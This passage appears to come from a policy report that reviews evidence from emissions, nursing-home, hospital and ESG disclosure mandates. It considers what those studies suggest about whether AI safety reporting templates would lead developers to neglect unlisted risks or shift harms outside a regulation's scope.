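It also assumes that the rule has no effect on the exempt plants, which is a problem for studying crowding out. Suppose owners responded to the rule by moving dirty production to exempt plants, so that rates there rose by 2% instead of falling by 3%. The same calculation would give an effect of 12 points, even though the reporting plants were no cleaner than in the table.

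### Power plants on either side of a threshold

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program took effect in 2010. It generally requires facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. The program does not limit emissions.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. The government already collected emissions data from power plants of all sizes, so the researchers could follow the exempt plants too. After the programme began, emission rates at reporting plants fell by about 7% relative to exempt plants. Other versions of the analysis found falls of roughly 4% to 10%.

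The older data had been public but hard to find and compare. The new programme put them on an interactive map, so the 7% fall reflects the data being easier to see, not new information. The fall was 10% for plants owned by publicly traded companies, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign of shareholder pressure.

Some plants became cleaner by changing fuel. Reporting plants had 55% higher odds of switching their main fuel than exempt ones, and the increase came from coal and oil plants. Cheap gas may explain part of this, since a large coal plant might have gained more from switching than a small one.

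At companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants, emission rates at the exempt plants rose by 25% to 56%. These companies appeared to have shifted production to their smaller plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study.

This large rise is in emissions per unit of electricity, and some of the plants produced very little electricity. A quarter of the observations came from plants that generated about 500 megawatt-hours a year or less, compared with an average of 1.3 million. If a plant runs for only a few hours, the fuel it burns while starting up can change its emissions rate a lot without adding many tons of emissions.

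The rise also casts some doubt on the 7% figure, because these exempt plants were part of the comparison group. If a fifth of exempt plants raised their rates by 30% because of the programme, the group's average would rise by about 6%, which would account for most of a seven-point gap. The fuel switching suggests that reporting plants did improve, but perhaps by less than 7%.

### Why the company as a whole may not improve

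In the version of the study published in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang and colleagues wrote that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level". A company can produce this result with two plants. Suppose each plant emits one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The reporting plant generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the exempt plant generates 17,500. The company then uses the oldest generators at the reporting plant less and those at the exempt plant more.

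| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 100,000 tons | 93,000 tons | -7% |
| Exempt plant | 17,500 tons | 24,500 tons | +40% |
| Whole company | 117,500 tons | 117,500 tons | 0% |

The EPA's map would show a 7% improvement. The exempt plant would not appear on it because its emissions would still be below 25,000 tons.

The net effect depends heavily on the relative size of the plants. If the reporting plant generated a million megawatt-hours, a 7% cut would save 70,000 tons, and the extra 7,000 tons at the exempt plant would cancel only a tenth of that. For the two changes to cancel out, a company would need a fairly small reporting plant, several exempt ones, or a large shift of production between them.

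Alternatively, there may have been too little data to detect a reduction. In the 2021 working paper, 93% of the 744 company-level observations came from companies with at least one reporting plant, leaving only about 50 from companies with none. With so few for comparison, researchers could easily miss a real fall of 7%. The rise in rates at the exempt plants is more direct evidence that companies moved emissions between plants.

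### Reports that only a regulator sees

Industrial facilities began measuring their emissions for the programme in January 2010 and had to submit their first reports to the EPA by 30 September 2011. The public couldn't see the figures until 11 January 2012. Tomar (2023) used this gap in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

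Tomar compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. After publication, emissions at the American facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. This figure measures total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output. Companies also spent more on equipment, and Tomar found no sign that they had simply cut production or moved it abroad.

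Managers seem to have learned from each other's figures. Facilities that emitted more per unit of output than similar ones later made larger cuts. Tomar could predict these cuts from the data managers could see at the time, but not from newer data the EPA had not yet published. Differences in emissions within an industry also shrank by 20% to 31%.

Measurement alone had no clear effect. Tomar found no significant fall in carbon dioxide while facilities were reporting only to the EPA, even though they could expect publication to follow. The evidence for this period is weaker because most facilities had no recorded emissions for 2008 and 2009, so Tomar had to estimate them. Facilities may also have needed more than two years to plan and install new equipment.

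Tomar's result is a reason to expect less from the confidential parts of AI reporting in California and the EU, because developers can't compare themselves with reports they never see. Even published AI reports may not help much, since the American emissions data covered individual boilers and furnaces, while few companies in the Hiroshima framework gave any test results.

However, the EPA was mainly collecting data for possible future policy, and it had taken no enforcement action under the programme when Tomar wrote. A confidential report could change a company's behaviour if the company expected a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, to read and act on it.

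Confidentiality could also reduce crowding out, because a company gains little by moving its problems out of public view if the public can't see the report. But the company would still have a reason to concentrate on listed risks if the regulator judged it on those alone.

Tomar disagrees with Yang and colleagues about where the pressure came from. Tomar found larger cuts in states whose senators favoured climate action, and no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The findings may differ because power companies face different pressures from the other industries that Tomar studied. If the political explanation applies to AI, voluntary templates would have more effect when companies expect binding rules to follow.

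### The UK carbon mandate

Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies' profit margins did not change significantly.

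Here, too, some of the information was already available. A European register listed emissions from individual sites, and more than two-thirds of the affected companies took part in a voluntary disclosure scheme. The mandate saved readers from tracing each site to its owner and adding up the figures. It also introduced other reporting duties, including some on environmental matters, and Downar and colleagues couldn't rule out that these contributed to the fall.

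A British company could lower its total by buying more from suppliers, whose emissions mostly didn't count towards it. It couldn't do so by moving emissions between its own plants, as American power companies apparently did. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* reports that direct emissions rose at the affected companies' foreign suppliers, especially those with long and close relationships with them. Downar and colleagues had no data on sites outside Europe, so their 8% could overstate the fall in global emissions, but they cited earlier research that found no evidence of companies moving emissions between countries.

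In both countries, the rise seems to have occurred just outside the boundary of what companies had to report. AI laws that cover only the most advanced models or the largest developers have similar boundaries. A company could respond by putting a risky feature into a smaller model or by letting a business customer build it. Either response would resemble the findings of the emissions studies more closely than neglecting an unlisted harm in a model the law covers.

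### The nursing-home report cards

In April 2002, Medicare's administrators began publishing report cards on nursing homes in six states: Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington. They extended the scheme, called the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, to the whole country that November. The cards gave comparable figures on a few aspects of residents' health, such as the percentage who needed help with daily activities.

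In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on reported measures and worsened on unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other resources devoted to quality. They therefore seem to have moved effort from unreported to reported care, as the multitask model predicts when the two compete for it.

A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows where the deterioration occurred. Lu compared 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, some in the six pilot states and the rest in states without report cards. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and cite each one that falls below the minimum standard. Report cards led to about 1.2 more citations per inspection.

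The extra citations were mostly for residents' quality of life and the administration of the home, which the report cards didn't cover. Citations for unreported aspects of nursing care hardly changed. Lu suggested that work on the reported measures also improved some of this care, which may have offset the competition for nurses' time.

The reported measures improved unevenly. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%, and fewer residents were confined to bed. The other three measures Lu tested did not change significantly. Charitable homes responded much as commercial ones did, so a non-profit mission didn't protect the unreported work. That is a reason for caution when an AI company says its mission will keep it from neglecting unlisted risks.

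Publicity about the report cards might have made inspectors in the pilot states stricter, which would also have raised citations. But stricter inspectors would probably have found more problems in nursing care too. With only six pilot states, unrelated events in one or two could also have affected the result.

### The evidence that unreported care improved

Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse found more encouraging results in post-acute care, which is usually nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. In their study of 13,683 skilled nursing facilities between 1999 and 2005, reported and unreported care both improved overall after the report cards appeared.

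*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* covers the same years but measures unreported quality by how often patients returned to hospital within 30 days for reasons that better care might have prevented. Its comparison group was small homes exempt from the report cards. Two of the three reported measures improved, but returns to hospital did not fall significantly and in some cases rose.

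| | Lu's study of pilot states | Werner, Konetzka and Kruse | Study of returns to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2002 | 1999 to 2005 | 1999 to 2005 |
| Unreported quality | Citations from inspectors | Other aspects of clinical care | Preventable returns to hospital within 30 days |
| Main comparison | Pilot states and other states | Care before and after report cards, and its link with changes in reported care | Reporting homes and small exempt homes |
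| Unreported result | Worse on quality of life and administration; little change in nursing care | Better overall | No significant improvement; sometimes worse |

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Lu found deterioration mainly outside clinical care, while Werner and colleagues looked only at clinical care. A nurse who checks a resident more often because of a reported measure may notice other medical problems, but those checks leave less time to organise activities or answer complaints. Homes could therefore have improved their unreported clinical care while making residents' daily lives worse.

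The studies' different lengths may also matter. Lu's companion paper covers only the first few months of the scheme, when homes had had little time to hire staff or change their routines. Werner and colleagues followed homes for about three years after the scheme began, so any early disruption could have faded by the end.

Lu's comparison better separates the effect of report cards from other changes because only some states had the cards, but it was possible only until November 2002. Over the longer period, care might have improved for unrelated reasons, such as better medical practice or pressure from other regulators. Comparison with the exempt small homes helps with this problem, and the study that used them found no clear improvement in unreported quality. But whether patients return to hospital also depends on their doctors and on how ill they were to begin with, so a home could improve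 its care without much effect on the rate of return.

The studies support the idea that reporting crowds out work unlike the reported work, and probably has some spillover into closely related work. They provide little evidence that report cards made nursing homes worse overall. Lu warned that homes might be using limited resources well if the reported measures mattered most to residents' health. In *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), prepared for a US Senate committee, she described "teaching to the test" as a concern but still supported public disclosure.

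### What happened at low-scoring homes

Werner and colleagues found that unreported care improved overall. It improved most at homes that scored well on the reported measures or had made significant progress on them, but stayed the same or got worse at low-scoring homes.

Managers at the better homes may have used the report cards to find weaknesses across their whole operation, while those at struggling homes had no spare staff and could only move nurses from one task to another. Alternatively, the homes with low scores may already have been in decline. A home with a new, incompetent manager would probably do badly on both reported and unreported care, with or without report cards.

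AI companies might show the opposite pattern, because the weakest developers do little unlisted safety work that they could cut. Even a bad nursing home has to feed, wash and talk to its residents, so it provides unreported care that it can cut. The AI developers most likely to cut unlisted work may be those with a small safety team that covers several harms and no money to expand it when a new reporting duty arrives.

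### Related work in hospitals

Evidence from hospitals also suggests that disclosure improves unlisted work when it resembles the listed work. *Direct and Spillover Effects of Quality Disclosure Regulation* (Deore, Holzhacker and Krishnan, 2024) examines records from California hospitals from 1995 to 2014. After the state began disclosing death rates for certain ailments, patients' risk of dying from those ailments fell by 11.5% to 23%. The risk also fell by an estimated 15.2% for medically related ailments whose death rates were not disclosed.

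*Quality Improvement Spillovers* examines a national programme that gave hospitals incentives to keep certain patients from being readmitted within 30 days. Readmissions also fell among patients the programme didn't target, particularly when their treatment resembled that of the targeted patients. The programme did more than publish information, so it is weaker evidence about disclosure than the California study.

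These findings suggest that an AI reporting template listing biological weapons could improve work on unlisted risks that need similar tests, but would probably do little to improve work on emotional dependence. A government that can list only a few risks might therefore choose ones that differ from each other, so that more of the unlisted risks resemble a listed one.

### When the scrutiny ends

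*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes respond strongly to a central quality inspection, but nearly all the changes disappear as soon as it ends. Inspection ratings still help identify better homes, since these tend to do better in inspections, but they overstate the quality of care on an ordinary day.

AI companies could behave similarly around a model's release, when they must finish tests and reports. They might move computing power and staff to the listed risks for a few weeks, then return them to other work. A study of only those weeks would find crowding out, even if there was hardly any over the whole year.

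The greenhouse gas programme could show whether disclosure has a more lasting effect. In 2025 the EPA proposed to reconsider the programme, and members of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and other professionals, objected in *Arbitrary and Insufficient Reasoning for the Reconsideration of EPA’s Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (Barrett, Cane and colleagues, 2025). If publication stopped, power plants that had switched from coal to gas would be unlikely to switch back, but companies could much more quickly bring back production they had moved to exempt plants. Researchers could study this as long as another agency kept collecting data from the power plants.

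### How well these cases fit AI companies

The nursing home case is closer to AI reporting than the power plant case. The report cards covered some kinds of quality and left out others within the same building, much as an AI template lists only some of the harms a model might cause. At the power plants, the listed and unlisted items were sites that produced the same gas, and a company can move electricity production between sites. An AI company can't make a model safer against cyberattacks by moving the danger into an unlisted harm such as emotional dependence. The unlisted harm would grow only if the company spent less effort on it or made a design choice that reduced the listed harm but worsened the unlisted one.

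Nursing homes and power plants also reported results in comparable figures. AI templates mostly call for descriptions, which a company can often improve by editing the text. AI companies are therefore probably under less pressure to move staff from unlisted to listed risks, or to do better on the listed ones. This could change if governments began to require test scores, which competitors and customers could compare.

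The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. We can't infer from a 7% fall in emission rates how much a template would increase safety testing, and an extra 1.2 citations per inspection has no obvious equivalent in AI. Researchers would also have far fewer frontier developers to study than the 5,000 or so nursing homes in Lu's companion paper.

But the largest difference is that researchers in both fields could measure what the public reports left out, whereas no official inspects AI companies' work on unlisted risks. Outsiders could fill a small part of this gap by running the same tests for an unlisted harm, such as discrimination, on models released before and after a new template, and comparing the change with the change on listed harms. Companies sometimes withdraw older models, so the testers would have to start before the template took effect. They would also need to keep the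 tests private to stop developers from training models to pass them. Even then, a newer model may discriminate less simply because it is more capable, so the results would not show how many people had worked on the problem.

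## Sustainability reporting: how ESG categories change what companies count as important

Companies that publish environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports often have some choice of topics, unlike nursing homes, which could not choose which aspects of care went on their report cards. AI developers have a similar choice when they decide which risks belong in a safety framework. ESG covers carbon emissions, workplace injuries, bribery and dozens of other matters. No report can treat them all in depth, so companies and standard-setters use tests of materiality to choose among them.

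### Two ways to choose topics

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit founded in 2011, wrote a separate list of topics for each of 77 industries. The list for airlines includes greenhouse gas emissions, and the one for online retailers includes data privacy. SASB looked for topics that would interest a reasonable investor and were likely to affect a typical company's finances. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Corporate Sustainability*, explain that working groups commented on each draft, with a third of the members from companies, a third from financial markets and a third from elsewhere. The researchers recognised that companies might use the process to keep labour problems off a list, or campaigners to get environmental issues onto one.

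The other approach lets each company decide which topics are important. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to use a "double materiality" test. Berg's *Aggregate Confusion and the Challenge of ESG Measurement* defines financial materiality as covering risks and opportunities for the company, and double materiality as adding the company's impact on the world. A topic belongs in the report if it passes either half of the test. Suppose a company earns more when lonely users become dependent on its chatbot, and nobody sues. Dependence would pass the impact half but might fail the financial half. American annual reports use only the financial half.

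Companies have less freedom once they have chosen their topics. According to Stefani and Gabor, their reports must follow EU standards with many datapoints, use a machine-readable format and go through an audit. Each topic a company calls material therefore adds work, which is a reason to call fewer topics material. Developers that follow the EU's AI code have a similar reason not to name a fifth systemic risk.

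### What executives talked about

In 2012, SASB announced when it would release provisional standards for each sector, and the releases continued until early 2016. *Disclosure standards and communication norms* (Bochkay, Hales and Serafeim, 2021) uses this schedule to study earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which executives discuss results with analysts and investors. Its difference-in-differences analysis compares companies whose industry had a standard with companies whose industry did not yet have one.

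Companies' discussion of the topics listed for their industry rose by 21.3% relative to the median. The published version of the study covers 2,915 companies over 13 years, according to Texas McCombs' *Standards Boost Sustainability Talk*. Discussion rose by 58% among companies that had said little about these topics and by 8% among those that had said a lot. The 58% figure is large partly because those companies started from almost nothing.

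The 2021 version also reported that companies talked less about ESG topics that SASB had left off their industry's list, while the total amount of ESG discussion did not change. The listed topics crowded out the others, at least in what companies said.

Competition for time on the call probably wasn't the only cause. Companies that had already talked a lot about topics both on and off SASB's list cut the unlisted ones without saying significantly more about the listed ones. Executives may have concluded from the list that investors wouldn't mind if they dropped the other topics.

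A factory can keep reducing its water use after the chief executive stops mentioning it, so the study provides little evidence about the work companies do. One of its authors, Hales, also chaired SASB's standards board, and another, Serafeim, had been involved in developing the standards. Both the rise in listed topics and the fall in unlisted ones make the standards look influential.

The increase was statistically significant only in industries where company representatives had disagreed about which topics mattered. AI developers disagree about which risks are serious, so an official list might affect what they discuss more than it would in a field where companies already agree.

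### Whether the listed topics deserved priority

Neglecting unlisted topics would do little harm if those topics didn't matter. Khan and colleagues tested whether they mattered to shareholders. They took outside ratings of 2,396 American companies and divided the 124 rating items by whether SASB considered them material for a company's industry. Only 13 items were material in health care, compared with 32 in services.

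Each year, researchers compared the share returns of companies whose scores on material sustainability topics had improved most with those of companies whose scores had improved least, after allowing for changes in size, profitability and other characteristics. The most improved companies' shares returned between 2.7 and 7.5 percentage points a year more, depending on the method. Improvement on immaterial topics brought no consistent advantage.

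Companies that did well only on material topics also beat those that did well on both kinds, by 3.3 points a year. This could mean that companies do better by concentrating on a short list, but the groups contained only about 35 to 50 companies each, and Khan and colleagues did not put much weight on the comparison.

The study can't show whether SASB changed companies' priorities, because most of its ratings, which went back to 1991, predate SASB's lists. Later researchers have also questioned its finding about share returns. In *Material ESG Alpha* (2023), Ahn, Patatoukas and Skiadopoulos reproduced an advantage of 0.22% a month, but it disappeared when they allowed for the usual returns of profitable, slow-growing companies. Such companies tended to improve their material scores, and investors could have expected good returns from them anyway. A reanalysis by Berchicci and King found a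 weaker and more complicated link between sustainability and share prices than the original study suggested, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*.

Ahn and colleagues did not think their result invalidated SASB's standards, because information can be useful to investors without predicting returns. But their criticism would apply to any study that found fewer incidents at AI companies with better safety frameworks. The richest developers can afford both good policy writers and good safety researchers, so the frameworks might have nothing to do with the lower number of incidents.

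### What companies did

Bochkay, Choi and Hales (2022) found in *When companies choose their reporting standards* that companies that adopted SASB's standards had fewer sustainability violations, lower greenhouse gas emissions and less pollution, particularly where SASB listed those issues for their industry. In a summary of an early version, *The Real Impact of Voluntary ESG Disclosure Standards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), they wrote that "what gets voluntarily disclosed gets managed". By the February 2026 revision, they described the results as associations and had removed "real effects" from the title. The change seems right, because size, type of investor and earlier reporting habits all helped to predict which companies adopted the standards and could also explain their better records.

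*A double-edged sword* (Göttsche, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using dates that no individual company chose, those on which SASB classified each industry's topics, and by measuring performance with scores from an outside data firm, RepRisk. Researchers could copy this design for AI only if governments introduced a template for some developers before others.

Self-selection is less of a concern when reporting is compulsory. In 2014 the EU passed a directive requiring large listed companies to publish annual non-financial reports from the 2017 financial year. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* that these companies increased their social responsibility activities, starting before the directive took effect.

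The 2014 directive covered broad areas and left companies much freedom over what to report. The increase is therefore evidence that a reporting duty can lead companies to do more in general, but it is little evidence about topics the directive left out. Social responsibility is also harder to observe than emissions, and many studies of the directive use companies' own reports or outside ratings, which may improve just because a company discloses more.

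Ratings can put pressure on the weakest companies. In *Shamed and Able*, Chatterji and Toffel (2007) studied what happened when a rating agency extended its environmental ratings to more companies. Among more than 650 American companies, the poorly rated ones that could improve cheaply improved the most. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) reports that companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

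CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study in which companies gave less after being rated as generous donors. The researchers suspected that managers didn't want to seem careless with shareholders' money or attract more scrutiny. An AI developer with the best safety score might similarly worry that investors would think it was moving too slowly.

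Work on unlisted topics isn't always worth protecting. Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon found that companies sometimes improved on immaterial issues to divert attention from poor performance on material ones. An AI company could, for example, publicise its work on energy use to distract from weak security. But "immaterial" in these studies means unimportant to investors, and such a topic could be very important to someone the company harms.

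### Why raters disagree

A poor ESG rating gives a company a clear target only if other raters would also have marked it down, and often they wouldn't. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five prominent agencies, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) examined six agencies and divided the disagreement into three parts. The examples in the table are illustrations.

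| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both raters assess labour practices, but one looks for a written policy and the other counts incidents | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes political lobbying and the other leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both include labour and lobbying, but one gives labour more importance | 6% |

Raters' general opinion of a company also influenced how they measured it in particular categories. A company with a good reputation could therefore get a better score for its labour practices than the evidence justified.

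A shared list of topics addresses differences in scope but not in measurement. If the proportions were similar for AI, more than half the disagreement would remain even if every reviewer used the same list of risks. Two reviewers could both assess harmful manipulation and reach opposite conclusions because one checked whether the company had a policy and the other tested the model on volunteers.

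Governments could go further and prescribe the tests. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage work on better ones. The objection seems stronger for AI, where a test may become too easy within months. But a company has little reason to improve its score if a different reviewer might reverse it.

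### Selective disclosure

A company can publish a long report and still omit its worst problems. Suppose it reports eight of its ten environmental impacts, but the missing two cause 80% of the damage. Counting topics would make the report look 80% complete, even though it covers only 20% of the damage.

*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) discusses when companies' environmental reports reflect accountability and when they are symbolic. The full study, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The most environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. They had the most to hide, but campaigners were also more likely to check what they left out.

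Prominent AI developers might behave similarly, although some of the most closely watched companies gave brief answers with links to other documents under the Hiroshima framework. Repeating the study for AI would be difficult because researchers can estimate the damage from a ton of a pollutant but have no comparable figures for manipulation or emotional dependence. They can count the risks missing from a report without knowing how much harm those risks represent.

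Adopting a framework doesn't guarantee more specific text. Altiorem's *What do sustainability disclosures disclose?* summarises research in which most voluntary mechanisms, including SASB's standards and external assurance, were associated with text that was 3% to 11% less specific and had 4% to 14% fewer sentences with numbers. These reports also contained less padding and often more tables, so companies may have moved some numbers from the text into tables. Only the Science Based Targets initiative, under which companies set targets for cutting emissions, was associated with both more specific text and more numbers.

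*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) suggests that voluntary schemes may need firmer agreement on what good disclosure looks like for each topic. An AI template might apply this by replacing "describe your red teaming" with a request for the number of testers, how much time they had and how often they succeeded.

### Eligible and aligned activities in the EU Taxonomy

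The EU Taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable activities, is an attempt to supply this kind of detail. An activity is "eligible" if the EU's technical rules describe it, whether or not the company carries it out cleanly. To be "aligned", it must also meet technical criteria for contributing substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives and doing no significant harm to the other five, and the company must meet minimum social standards. Making passenger cars is eligible, for instance, but until the end of 2025 only cars that emitted less than 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre could meet the climate criterion.

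Companies report what share of their turnover, capital spending and operating costs is eligible and what share is aligned. An activity the rules don't describe counts as neither, however clean it is.

The aligned share can rise because a company has changed what it invests in or because it has finished its paperwork. Suppose a carmaker invests €100 million a year, of which €60 million is eligible. It spends €35 million on projects that meet the criteria, but can document only €20 million of that.

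| | First year | Second year, paperwork only | Second year, investment moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as eligible | €60m | €60m | €60m |
| Reported as aligned | €20m | €35m | €35m |
| Actually spent on projects that meet the criteria | €35m | €35m | €50m |

A company can report more ESG-aligned investment than the year before either by changing its plans or by relabeling existing projects. The second year's published figures are identical in both cases, so a researcher would need accounts for individual projects in both years to tell them apart. A rise in aligned investment is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its plans. AI developers can relabel existing research in the same way.

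### What the EU removed in 2026

The EU has since cut back its reporting rules through the Omnibus I Directive. The directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to put most of it into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The table combines the old and new size limits from Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* with changes from DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* and EY's *EU adopts major reforms to streamline CSRD sustainability reporting*.

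| CSRD rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of company | At least two of three: 250 employees, €50m turnover, €25m balance sheet | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450m turnover |
| Smaller listed companies | Covered | Exempt |
| Standards for particular sectors | Part of the plan | Removed |
| Right to withhold information | Narrower | Wider |

About 80% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report, according to estimates in Greenstep's *CSRD and Omnibus*. The EU also removed the sector standards, its nearest equivalent to SASB's industry lists. Companies that still report will depend more on their own judgement of what is material.

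Researchers could use the cuts to test whether a template's effects outlast it, by comparing companies just below the 1,000-employee limit with those just above it. Even if the exempt companies kept working on the topics they had expected to report, the reason might be that customers still asked about those topics. The comparison will be harder because the EU had already postponed reporting for many companies, so some had prepared for a report they never had to publish.

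### Investors, measures and auditors

SASB wrote its lists for investors, whom companies wanted to please. Serafeim (2020) found that share prices were more informative when companies disclosed more on SASB's topics, while disclosure on other topics made no apparent difference. Governments write AI reporting templates mostly for regulators and the general public. The change in what executives discussed is therefore most likely to recur in AI where companies care how the reader reacts, as they do with the EU's AI Office.

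AI developers could easily repeat the early response to the EU directive, since they also see drafts of the rules. They are less likely to repeat the response to poor environmental ratings, because that response depended on a result outsiders could check rather than a document the company could rewrite.

Auditors could help if they examined how an AI developer chose its topics as well as what it wrote about them. But they would have trouble detecting a harm that the developer had never looked for. External assurance was also among the mechanisms associated with less specific sustainability reports.
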